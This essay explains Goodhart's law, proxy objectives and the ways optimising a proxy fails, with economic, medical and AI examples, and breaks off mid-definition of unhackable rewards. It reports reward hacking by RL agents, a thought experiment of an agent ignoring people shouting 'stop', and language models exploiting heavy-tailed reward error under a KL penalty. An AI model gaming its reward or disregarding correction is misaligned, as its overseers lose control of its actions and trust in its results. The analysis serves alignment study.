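# Goodhart's Law and Incomplete Objectives: How Proxies Fail and How to Read a Change of Objective

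## What is a proxy objective, and what does Goodhart's law say?

A proxy objective is a measure that people or machines pursue in place of something harder to state or measure. Schools work on test scores because they care about education, and governments watch gross domestic product because they care about welfare. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once somebody uses it as a target. Economists and scholars of public administration have worked with the idea for half a century. Artificial intelligence researchers took it up because they often train systems to maximise a number that is rarely exactly what they want.

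A university department that wants good research can't measure it directly, so it might count papers instead. Good research is the *intended quantity*, which the measure is meant to stand for, and the paper count is the *proxy*. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, describes what happens when such a department tries to maximise the count. At first research improves. But time is limited, and eventually the quickest way to get another paper is to publish a variation on the last one. Significance and originality don't affect the count, so the department sacrifices them. It publishes many versions of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

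*Optimisation pressure* drives the department from the good phase into the bad one. The term means how hard a process searches for options that score highly on an objective. A department that looks at its paper count once a year exerts very little pressure. Its staff write the papers they would have written anyway, so the count is a fair sign of how the research is going. If every promotion depends on the count, staff will look for ways to raise it, including some the head of department never imagined.

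Proxies are still useful because, as Neth points out, they let people make decisions when the true values are too complicated to measure. A department without any measure would still have to choose someone to promote.

### Where the law comes from

Goodhart's law began as something close to a joke about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, and they began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy as a manageable step towards that. Money can be defined in several ways, such as cash alone or cash plus various kinds of bank deposit, and each country chose the definition that had so far kept the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart allows that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have weakened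 some of them anyway. But the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures of money that central banks had targeted.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed a law that covered the case: any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". By Goodhart's own account, the line was based on some limited observation, with no deeper analysis. Goodhart told the interviewer in Radix UK's *Big data* that this throwaway line in a speech had brought more fame than perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

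Goodhart's original wording is narrower than later versions. It concerns the relationship between two quantities, money and income, and what happens when an authority tries to control one in order to move the other. The relationship breaks down, though the central bank may still measure the money stock with perfect accuracy. Goodhart argues that this happens because a new method of control gives people a reason to change their behaviour. This is also the core of the economist Robert Lucas's critique of using past data to forecast what will happen under a new policy. Goodhart adds that the authorities have incentives too. They like to show that they have met their targets, and they may ignore it when they notice somebody manipulating the outcome.

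The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, stated versions of much the same idea from 1969 onwards. According to Campbell's law, the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the number and the more the number will distort the process it monitors. Campbell's police example shows both effects. Some American departments were judged on their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise the rate by leaving a complaint unrecorded until they had solved it, which corrupted only the statistic. They could also distort police work itself by offering burglars lighter sentences for confessing to a string of old burglaries. The burglar who confessed to the most crimes, quite possibly including some that somebody else had committed, then got the best deal. Campbell took this sort of evidence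 seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

The management scholar Steven Kerr published a third version in 1975, in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Kerr focused more on rewards than on numbers. Universities, for instance, hope for good teaching but reward publications. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that many of these arrangements are less foolish than they look, because a modern organisation often has to serve two contradictory goals at once. If they are right, an outsider cannot conclude that someone has made a mistake just because the reward doesn't match the stated hope.

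The wording of Goodhart's law that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. It appears in her *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which is about the spread of auditing in British universities. Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, a writer on accountability who had made the point in similar words the year before. The accompanying example was the upper-second-class degree, which becomes less useful for judging a particular student the more everyone expects students to get one. AI researchers usually prefer a wording that mentions optimisation. *Goodhart’s Law*, on LessWrong, a discussion site where people have argued about AI alignment for many years, describes a proxy that stops being a good proxy once it becomes the target of optimisation pressure.

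Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend to" collapse. Strathern dropped that qualification and wrote that a measure "ceases" to be good. Goodhart's weaker claim is safer, and *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) shows why. It models a statistician who fits a prediction formula to old data that nobody had faked, publishes it, and then applies it to people who can fake their characteristics at a cost. Suppose a lender uses such a formula to score loan applicants. Each unit of some characteristic adds β points to an applicant's score, and faking *a* units costs the applicant (c/2)a². The applicant's net gain is βa − (c/2)a², which is largest when a = β/c, so the score comes out too high by β²/c. Hennessy and Goodhart call this excess Goodhart bias. It grows with the square of the weight β, and applicants fake the most heavily weighted characteristics most.

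In this version of the model, every applicant fakes by the same amount, so their order does not change. A lender who knows c can subtract β²/c from every score and predict as well as before. Applicants keep faking because anyone who stopped would fall behind, although it no longer gains them anything. The score therefore remains useful after it becomes a target and people game it, contrary to the familiar form of Goodhart's law. This result depends on strong assumptions, above all that the lender knows c and that c is the same for every applicant.

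Neither wording explains how a measure goes bad. Sometimes only the reporting changes. *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, by Hood and Piotrowska, examines how British officials categorized public spending. When a government declares a category "protected", officials have a reason to file as much spending as possible under it, and the reported figure rises above the true one even if actual spending stays the same. In Neth's department, the count of papers is accurate, but the work has changed. Later writers have sorted such failures into four mechanisms, only one of which is deliberate gaming.

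### Three kinds of proxy

Proxies also differ in how they fall short to begin with, before anyone puts pressure on them. Neth distinguishes three kinds.

A *subset proxy* leaves out some of the features that matter. Health depends on many things, most of them hard to measure, and a step counter tracks only one. The department has a subset proxy if it cares about the number, originality and significance of its staff's papers but measures only the number.

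Another kind of proxy includes the right features but gives them the wrong weights. Suppose the department cares about research three times as much as teaching, but nobody has worked that out, so the appraisal form weights the two scores equally and adds them. A lecturer could plan a year that yields 2 points of research and 4 of teaching, or one that yields 3 of research and 2 of teaching. The first scores higher on the form, by 6 points to 5, but the second is better by the department's real values, by 11 to 10.

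A *correlated proxy* measures something other than what people want that happens to move with it. Monetary targets are an example. Central banks ultimately wanted to control inflation, and they targeted the money stock because it had moved with incomes in the past.

Whether a measure is a subset proxy or merely a correlated one depends on what its users want. For a department that sees some value in each extra paper, the paper count is a subset proxy. For one that would be happy for its staff to publish a single great paper in ten years, the count is only correlated with good research, and perhaps not very well. To repair the measure, the first department can add what it left out, but the second has to ask why papers and good research went together, and whether they still will when people start writing papers to raise the count.

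### Reward functions and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to get a high score. The designers write a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to states, actions or outcomes. The system learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training repeatedly adjusts the policy to bring in more reward. The reward function is nearly always a proxy for what the designers want, and training directly optimises the policy for it. Embarrassment might stop a person from gaming a measure, but training has no such restraint unless someone builds one in.

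TDWI's *Goodhart’s Law and AI* (2026), an article on a trade site for data professionals, retells two well-known results. Researchers trained a simulated boat to race by rewarding it for collecting bonuses, and it learned to drive in circles collecting them without finishing the race. A robot meant to learn to move fast instead learned to make itself very tall and fall over, which covered the distance faster than walking. Both are examples of *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on the reward as written without achieving the intended goal.

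People did this long before computers did. Hood and Piotrowska recall a cartoon from the Soviet magazine *Krokodil* in which a nail factory meets its annual target, set in tons, by making one enormous nail. They warn that the cartoon may be apocryphal, though writers often tell the story as history. They note that the nail is real, so the factory has not lied, and that no rule forbids making it, but that it defeats the purpose of the plan.

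In Goodhart's story about the central banks, people noticed the target and responded to it, but nobody did so in the boat race. Collecting bonuses and finishing the course had looked like the same task to the designers, and training produced a boat that collected bonuses without finishing the course.

### Declared, intended and operative objectives

The word "objective" can mean several things, and treating them as the same causes much confusion. The *declared objective* is what somebody wrote down, such as a reward function, an instruction or a mission statement. The *intended objective* is what the people who wrote it wanted. The *operative objective* is whatever best explains what an agent or organisation does. It is close to what sociologists call an organisation's operative goals.

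The declared, intended and operative objectives can all differ in a single department. Suppose the criterion in the promotion rules is the number of papers, and everyone who voted for those rules did so to encourage good research. Over ten years of promotions, a candidate with twenty papers and no grants lost to one with six papers and a large grant, and the same thing happened in most of the other close cases. The declared objective is papers, the intended one is good research, and the operative one appears to be grant income. This can happen without any committee member lying or even noticing. An observer could not have learned it from the rules or by asking the committee what it valued, only from cases in which one candidate had more papers and another had more grant money.

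With the racing boat, the gap is between the declared objective and the intention behind it. The boat's behaviour fits the declared objective very well but does not do what was intended.

Anyone given a declared objective also has to decide how to interpret it. On the *definitional reading*, the declared objective is the complete statement of what is wanted. A lecturer who reads the promotion rules this way can split one result into four papers and see nothing wrong with it, because the paper count is all that is wanted. On the *evidential reading*, the declared objective is evidence about a wider objective that the people who set it did not fully write down. A lecturer who reads the rules this way asks what the department probably wanted when it chose to count papers, and concludes that it did not want results split up to raise the count.

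Campbell describes people who defended the definitional reading in public. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to questions that would appear on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a better score on that test. Most people thought this scandalous, but when Campbell wrote, they still disagreed about whether contractors could drill pupils on similar questions from other tests. The critics were sure that the goal went beyond what the contract stated, but they could not say exactly how far.

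## By what routes does a proxy come apart from what it stands for?

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, name four mechanisms by which optimisation breaks the link between a proxy and the intended quantity: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that several often operate at once. In most of their models, a single actor, the regulator, wants to maximise the intended quantity, G, but can see only the proxy, M. In the simplest version, the regulator sets a threshold for M and accepts only options that reach it. Raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure.

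### Regressional failure: selecting for error

Selecting for a high score on an inexact proxy also selects for error that raises the score. *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with basketball. Height helps a player, but the best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

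The simplest model is M = G + X, where X is the error. Suppose that G and X are independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of the other. Suppose also that both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. What should the regulator expect G to be when M equals some number m? G and X have the same distribution and contribute to M in the same way, so at M = m their expected values must be equal. Together they add up to m, so each is half of it:

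E[G | M = m] = m/2

An option that scores 4 has an expected G of 2, and the other 2 is error. One that scores 6 has an expected G of 3. A regulator who takes the scores at face value will be disappointed, and more so the higher the score. But expected G still rises with M, so the option with the highest score is still the best choice.

More generally, if G has variance a and the error has variance b, the expected G is a/(a + b) times m. A noisier proxy makes that share smaller but never negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the error depend on the goal. If the covariance between them is c, the share at high thresholds becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). It could be negative only if c were below −a, but then M and G would have been negatively correlated, and nobody would have chosen M as a proxy for G.

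Strathern's version of Goodhart's law holds in this model in one respect. Among options that pass a very high threshold, the correlation between M and G falls towards zero because their scores hardly differ. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the correlation falls extremely slowly. At a high enough threshold, M becomes nearly useless for ranking the top candidates against one another, even though they are better as a group than those a lower threshold would have let in. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of the law.

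### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's Curse

Decision analysts call much the same effect the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value gets less than the estimate on average, even if every estimate was unbiased. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer’s curse* quotes an example from the 2006 paper that introduced the term. Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the person who takes that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With thirty such options, the highest estimate would average about 2.

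The disappointment shrinks slowly as the options' true values move further apart. *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the spacing is one standard deviation, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time and still expects 0.54 too much on average. If it is three standard deviations, the chooser is right 98% of the time and expects 0.07 too much. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

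The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on the problem independently, stresses in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. This is right when all the estimates are equally reliable, but otherwise the decision can be bad too. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about nine times in ten, because at least one of the five less reliable estimates usually comes out well above $10.

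The usual remedy, which is Bayesian, is to start from what similar options have been worth and discount less reliable estimates more heavily. Suppose that similar options have averaged $0, with a standard deviation of $20. The corrected value is the estimate multiplied by 20²/(20² + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. This factor is the a/(a + b) of the regressional model. An estimate of $12 with s = $2 stays at about $11.90, while an estimate of $96 with s = $100 drops to about $3.70, so the chooser takes the good option. Arbital's article objects that this works only if the starting assumptions and the values of s are right, and that a wide enough search will turn up options for which they are wrong.

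Goodhart's Curse is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the optimizer's curse combined with Goodhart's law. An agent that optimises a proxy powerfully will tend to choose options whose proxy scores overstate the intended quantity, because many of the highest-scoring options are of this kind. This happens even if the agent has no ill will towards its designers. A more capable agent searches more options, so it is likely to find flaws that a weaker one would miss.

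*Goodhart's Curse* argues that an agent can fail even if it is built on the evidential reading, so that it treats its objective as an estimate of what people want and corrects the estimate as it learns. The designers still have to define what the agent is estimating, and they can get that wrong too. Suppose they define human values through some fact about human brains. While the agent knows little about brains, it responds when people shout "stop", because what people do is evidence about their brains. Once it has scanned a brain in detail, it no longer needs that evidence. If the flawed definition implies that people want heroin above all else, the agent supplies heroin and ignores the shouting. This thought experiment assumes a large mistake in the definition, but it gives a reason to think that an agent's uncertainty might protect people only for a while.

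The same article says that nobody had yet written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse. The normal model is an awkward case for the curse because, in that model, the option with the highest score is also the best choice.

### Heavy-tailed error

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa try to give some of those conditions in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the Alignment Forum. Their answer depends on the tails of the distributions, that is, on how quickly probability falls off as values become more extreme. It falls off quickly in a light-tailed distribution, such as that of human heights. In a normal distribution, for example, fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are at least five above. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of personal fortunes, probability falls off more slowly than any exponential curve.

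If G and X are both standard normal, the probability density of a pair is proportional to exp(−(G² + X²)/2). For a total of M = 10, an even split of 5 and 5 gives e⁻²⁵ and a lopsided split of 0 and 10 gives e⁻⁵⁰, so the even split is about 70 billion times likelier. Thomas and Kwa compare this with densities proportional to exp(−√|x|), for which the lopsided split is nearly four times likelier than the even one at M = 10 and about 60 times likelier at M = 100. With heavy tails, an extreme total usually comes from one extreme part. If the error X has the heavier tail, that part is almost always the error, and G is close to what it would have been without any selection.

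Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two theorems along these lines. Both assume that G and X are independent and that G has a finite mean. The first also requires X to be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed: if X₁ and X₂ are independent draws of X, the ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > t)/P(X > t) must approach 2 as t grows. Finally, G must have a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that tᵖP(G > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p greater than 1. Under these conditions, as the threshold t rises,

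E[G | M ≥ t] → E[G]

Extreme selection on the proxy ends up gaining nothing. The other theorem covers an error X with a very light tail, for which P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. In that case, if G has no upper bound, its expected value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also assume independence and work through particular pairs of distributions. In a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding x falls only as a fixed power of x.

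| Intended quantity | Error | Expected G as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to its unselected average |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail | Rises, then falls back to its unselected average |

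For a bounded goal with power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective a regulator should be. If the correlation between M and G is ρ, the regulator should accept at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options. With a correlation of 0.99, the regulator can select the top 14%, but to select the top 1% it needs a correlation of 0.99995. Hardly any measure of people or institutions is that good. The limit is sensitive to the assumptions, though. In one of the paper's examples, where the goal follows a power law too, the formula would put the limit at about one in 256, but the trouble starts only at about one in four million.

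With independent error, a higher G always makes an option more likely to pass the threshold, so selection can never push the expected G below its starting point. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang call further optimisation harmful in these cases, they mean that G falls from its peak. Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic when the whole gain disappears. One reader of the earlier post objected that ending up where one started isn't very bad. The reply was that they had chosen the word to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses one skill as it learns another.

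When a proxy's error depends on the goal G, selecting for high proxy values can lower G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of G, but its tail is heaviest where G is lowest. As the selection threshold rises, the expected G falls without limit. In a similar construction by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to occur where G is small, and extreme selection drives G to its minimum.

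Even light-tailed error can make selection on a proxy fail if the error depends on G. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, G is standard normal. Mediocre options, with G between −1 and 1, have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. An option without error scores 10 only if its G is ten standard deviations above average, whereas a mediocre option needs an error of only about five standard deviations, which is vastly more likely. Almost everything that passes a high threshold on the proxy is therefore mediocre.

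Kwa and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether heavy-tailed error defeats a common safeguard in training language models. Developers often train a model to maximise a learned reward but penalise it for departing from the original model's behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Very rare events hardly affect this statistic, so the penalty stays small for a model that behaves just like the original except that it very rarely produces an output with an enormous reward. If the error in the reward has a heavy tail, such a model's average reward can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero and the outputs get no better. This may not be happening yet, because the tails looked mostly light when the researchers sampled rewards from two open reward models. Others have still measured overoptimisation in such models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not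 independent in them.

### Extremal failure: leaving familiar conditions

The independence assumption is the weakest part of these models. Another reader of Thomas and Kwa's post objected that people usually worry about proxies because they behave differently in different circumstances. A smart expert can normally judge a research proposal by reading it, but that judgement may be worthless if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, and the resulting error will not resemble random noise. One of the two authors agreed that such failures matter more overall, but said they had set out to model something else.

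People choose a proxy because it tracks the intended quantity under ordinary conditions. Selecting for extreme scores then leads to conditions in which nobody has checked whether the proxy still tracks that quantity. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the extremal mechanism.

Sometimes the relationship between the proxy M and the goal G is the same everywhere, but people have learned too simple a version of it. Suppose the true relationship is G = M − M²/100, and nobody has ever seen an M above 5. At M = 5, G is 4.75, so G = M looks like a fair summary. A regulator who relies on it pushes M up to 150. G peaks at 25 when M is 50, falls back to zero when M is 100, and is −75 when M reaches 150. G ends up far below where it started, even though the example has no random error.

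In other cases the relationship itself changes at some point. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, an engineer can learn exactly how wind speed varies with height near the ground, but the pattern is different above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. A gauge can cause a similar problem if it reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. The worst storms will then do more damage than the readings suggest. Data from ordinary breezes will not reveal either problem, however much the engineer collects.

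### Causal failure: changing the measure and not the cause

So far the regulator has only chosen among existing options. Acting on the world to raise M brings another risk. M and G may go together because G causes M or because some third thing causes both, and in either case someone can raise M without improving G. A teacher can raise test marks by altering them, but the pupils learn no more than before. The teacher may still understand how marks normally relate to learning. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal failure doesn't require any uncertainty or mistake about the original relationship, since the regulator's own action changes it.

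The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known example from medicine. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it was reasonable to hope that the drugs would also save lives, and CAST tested whether they did. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the drugs, reports that the investigators enrolled patients between six days and two years after a heart attack who had at least six extra beats an hour. They randomised only patients in whom one of the drugs could suppress the beats, so the proxy was known to respond in the treatment group.

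They soon stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo, as NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) records. That is 8.3% against 3.5%. The abstract of the 1991 report, on the Heart Rhythm Society's page *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, breaks the deaths down by cause:

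| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |

The drugs suppressed the irregular beats that doctors were monitoring, but patients who took them were far more likely to die of irregular heart rhythms. The investigators did not know why. A later review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes the extra deaths to scar tissue and poor blood supply in hearts damaged by an earlier attack.

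Perhaps the damaged heart muscle caused both the extra beats and the sudden deaths, so that suppressing the beats left the danger in place. That would explain why the drugs did no good, but to kill people they must also have affected survival by some path that did not involve the extra beats. The investigators also stopped a follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, because there were too many cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment and little prospect of any long-term benefit, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: first CAST ... then CAST-II*. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a similar result with a drug for severe sepsis: patients who received it came out of shock sooner but died more often.

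Some medical proxies remain reliable when doctors intervene on them. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives the example of high blood pressure. Lowering it doesn't immediately make patients feel better, but there was ample trial evidence that it reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke, so a new blood-pressure drug needed only to lower blood pressure. Before CAST, doctors had evidence that extra heartbeats predicted death, but no comparable evidence that suppressing them prevented it. The extra beats may still have been a good way to identify the patients most at risk.

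### Adversarial failure: somebody else's goals

The adversarial mechanism requires a second party, whom Manheim and Garrabrant call the agent, with goals that differ from the regulator's. The regulator need not offer the agent anything. The agent only has to know which measure the regulator will use and act before the regulator does. Suppose a foundation funds the applications with the highest scores, and the scores reflect polish as well as quality. A consultant who wants the money to go to certain laboratories polishes only their applications. The foundation then picks the highest scores, and a large share of the money goes to those laboratories. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this kind of case as the closest to Campbell's law.

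A regulator can also create the problem by offering a reward, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras for the money. Before the bounty nobody bred them, so a dead cobra meant one fewer in the wild. The bounty gave people a reason to find other ways of producing dead cobras, and the authorities had not considered breeding. An agent can also earn a reward just by choosing which cases to take. A surgeon whose pay depends on survival rates might turn away the sickest patients, which would raise the rate without improving the surgery.

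An adversarial agent always works through one of the other three mechanisms: regressional, extremal or causal. The cobra breeders manipulated the measure directly, as do the loan applicants in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. Other agents add to the error in a proxy or push it into conditions where it no longer works. The agent contributes knowledge of the measure and a motive to exploit it. The other three kinds of failure can all happen without an opponent, as in CAST, where nobody was trying to beat the measure.

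Goodhart's Curse falls between the two groups. A powerful search can find the flaws in a proxy much as an opponent would, though it only optimizes for a high score. A lender can sometimes defend a credit score by keeping the formula secret from applicants, but the designers of an AI system cannot use this defense because the training process needs the reward in order to work.

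## When does maximising a narrow objective do harm?

A narrow objective usually causes more trouble by leaving things out than through random error. People or machines that maximise it may use up whatever it leaves out. They can still end up better off than they started, depending on how much the missing things matter and how low they can fall.

### What happens to omitted features

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. *True utility*, the model's version of the intended quantity, rises with every feature. But increasing any feature takes more resources, and only states within the resource limit are feasible. Each feature also has a lower bound. A machine receives a proxy that depends on only some of the features, and it changes the world step by step until the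 proxy is as high as the resource limit allows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each feature is measured as a number, and true utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. The best feasible mix would be 5 of each feature, for a total of 20. Maximising the proxy instead gives about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start the system with plenty of diversity and well-being. True utility rises at first, levels off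 and then falls quickly, and it ends below its starting value whichever two features are in the proxy.

They prove that if such a process settles, every omitted feature ends at its lower bound. Suppose the machine had stopped with community well-being still above the minimum. It could lower well-being a little, which would free some resources without changing the proxy, and then use them to increase advertising revenue, which would raise the proxy. So the proxy had not yet reached its maximum. The same argument applies to every omitted feature, however much people care about it.

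The proof assumes that the proxy rises with each feature it includes, but it makes no assumptions about true utility. Neth points out that it therefore also applies to proxies that are correlated with true utility. If people care only about x but maximise y, and the two draw on the same budget, maximising y leaves nothing for x and the correlation between them disappears.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that cost rises with every feature, which implies that giving up some of one feature always makes room for more of another. Real features often support each other. For example, exhausted staff write fewer papers, so a department that maximised its paper count would not drive its staff's well-being to the minimum, even if the promotion rules did not include it. But it would look after them only as far as doing so produced more papers.

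### A loss from one starting point and a gain from another

Neth works through a world with just two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and a state is feasible if

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before, so true utility is highest when x and y are equal. Then 2ˣ = 10, so x and y are each about 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64.

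Now suppose that beauty is hard to measure, so people maximise x alone. They cut y to 0, which still uses 1 of the budget of 20, and raise x until 2ˣ = 19. Wherever the world started, it ends up at about (4.25, 0), with a true utility of 4.25. This is a loss for a world that started at (3, 3) and a small gain for one that started at (2, 2). The table also gives the highest true utility along the way, assuming that people use up the spare budget before they cut y.

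| | Start at (2, 2) | Start at (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| True utility at the start | 4 | 6 |
| Highest true utility on the way | 6, at (4, 2) | 6.58, at (3.58, 3) |
| True utility at the end | 4.25 | 4.25 |

From (2, 2), maximising x at first raises true utility from 4 to 6 without changing y. Then the last 0.25 increase in x reduces y by 2, which erases nearly all of the gain.

Neth calls the shortfall from the best feasible state the *ideal proxy loss*. Here it is about 2.4 from either starting point, so finding out what people truly value and maximising that instead would be worth up to 2.4. The *actual proxy loss* is the drop from the starting state. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2). The ideal loss alone therefore doesn't show that the proxy did any harm.

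### Compactness and its problems

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which the harm has no limit, which Neth calls Compactness. Ignoring lower bounds for now, it requires that for every level of true utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are at least that good is closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must either violate the constraint or make things bad. The condition holds in Neth's example, where each further unit of x requires giving up more y than the last. It fails if the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Moving a unit from x to y always raises true utility there, so the proxy and true utility reach their maximum together.

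Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness is necessary and sufficient for the following result: if an omitted feature can fall far enough, maximising any incomplete proxy pushes true utility below any given level. If y could fall to −10 in Neth's example, maximising x would raise it only from 4.25 to 4.32 and leave true utility at −5.68.

Neth objects that the result depends too heavily on the proviso. Compactness holds in the original example, but a world that starts at (2, 2) ends up slightly better off because y cannot go below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the proviso in their theorem, but they claim in their introduction that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy leaves people arbitrarily worse off from any starting state, which is true only if things can get arbitrarily bad.

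Compactness is also too strong, because no utility function with a lower limit satisfies it. Suppose we replace x + y with an S-shaped function of x + y that lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks every state as before, and maximising x still leads to the same corner and does the same kind of damage. Compactness now fails, but a condition that tracks harm should not depend on whether utility has a lower limit.

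### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions to replace it. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimum, so it cannot lead to any of these states. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed sum. The proxy represents only some of them, and a fair settlement would probably not leave all the others with nothing.

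Minimal Balance doesn't imply that anyone is worse off than before. In the example, it holds even for a world that starts at (2, 2). A stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The best state with y = 0 has a true utility of 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where true utility is 4.

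| Condition | What it requires | Where maximising the proxy leads |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | The affordable states above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set | Below any chosen level, if an omitted feature can fall far enough |
| Minimal Balance | Every best feasible state keeps some omitted feature above its minimum | Below the best feasible state |
| Actual Balance | Some omitted feature is above its minimum, and minimising it would make things worse than they are now | Below the starting state |

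People who doubt that value comes in precise amounts can also use both of Neth's conditions. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best. Actual Balance requires a ranking of states, which need not be complete.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the theorem already establishes that the omitted feature will reach its minimum, and the condition adds that this would be worse than the present. But the condition gives people a question they can argue about in a particular case. If a department's papers currently have some significance, its members can ask whether any number of insignificant papers would make up for losing it. If the answer is no, maximising the count will eventually leave the department worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about the path the process takes, so the theorem can't be used to predict how soon this will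 happen. Neth adds that people may lack the control needed to drive every omitted feature to its minimum, though relying on that would be unwise.

Neth concludes that anyone who wants to make decisions by maximising something faces a dilemma. A utility function that includes everything of value is too complicated to write down, and one simple enough to write down will fail. A decision theorist might reply that nobody has to write the function down, because anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity, already acts as if maximising some utility function. Neth answers that the axioms guarantee only consistency, and an AI system could obey all of them while pursuing terrible ends.

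### Could every step be safe?

Nobody has to run a process to its limit. Training moves through a series of policies, and designers might hope to find a proxy so good that no increase in it ever comes with a decrease in what they want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy *unhackable*. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

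J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

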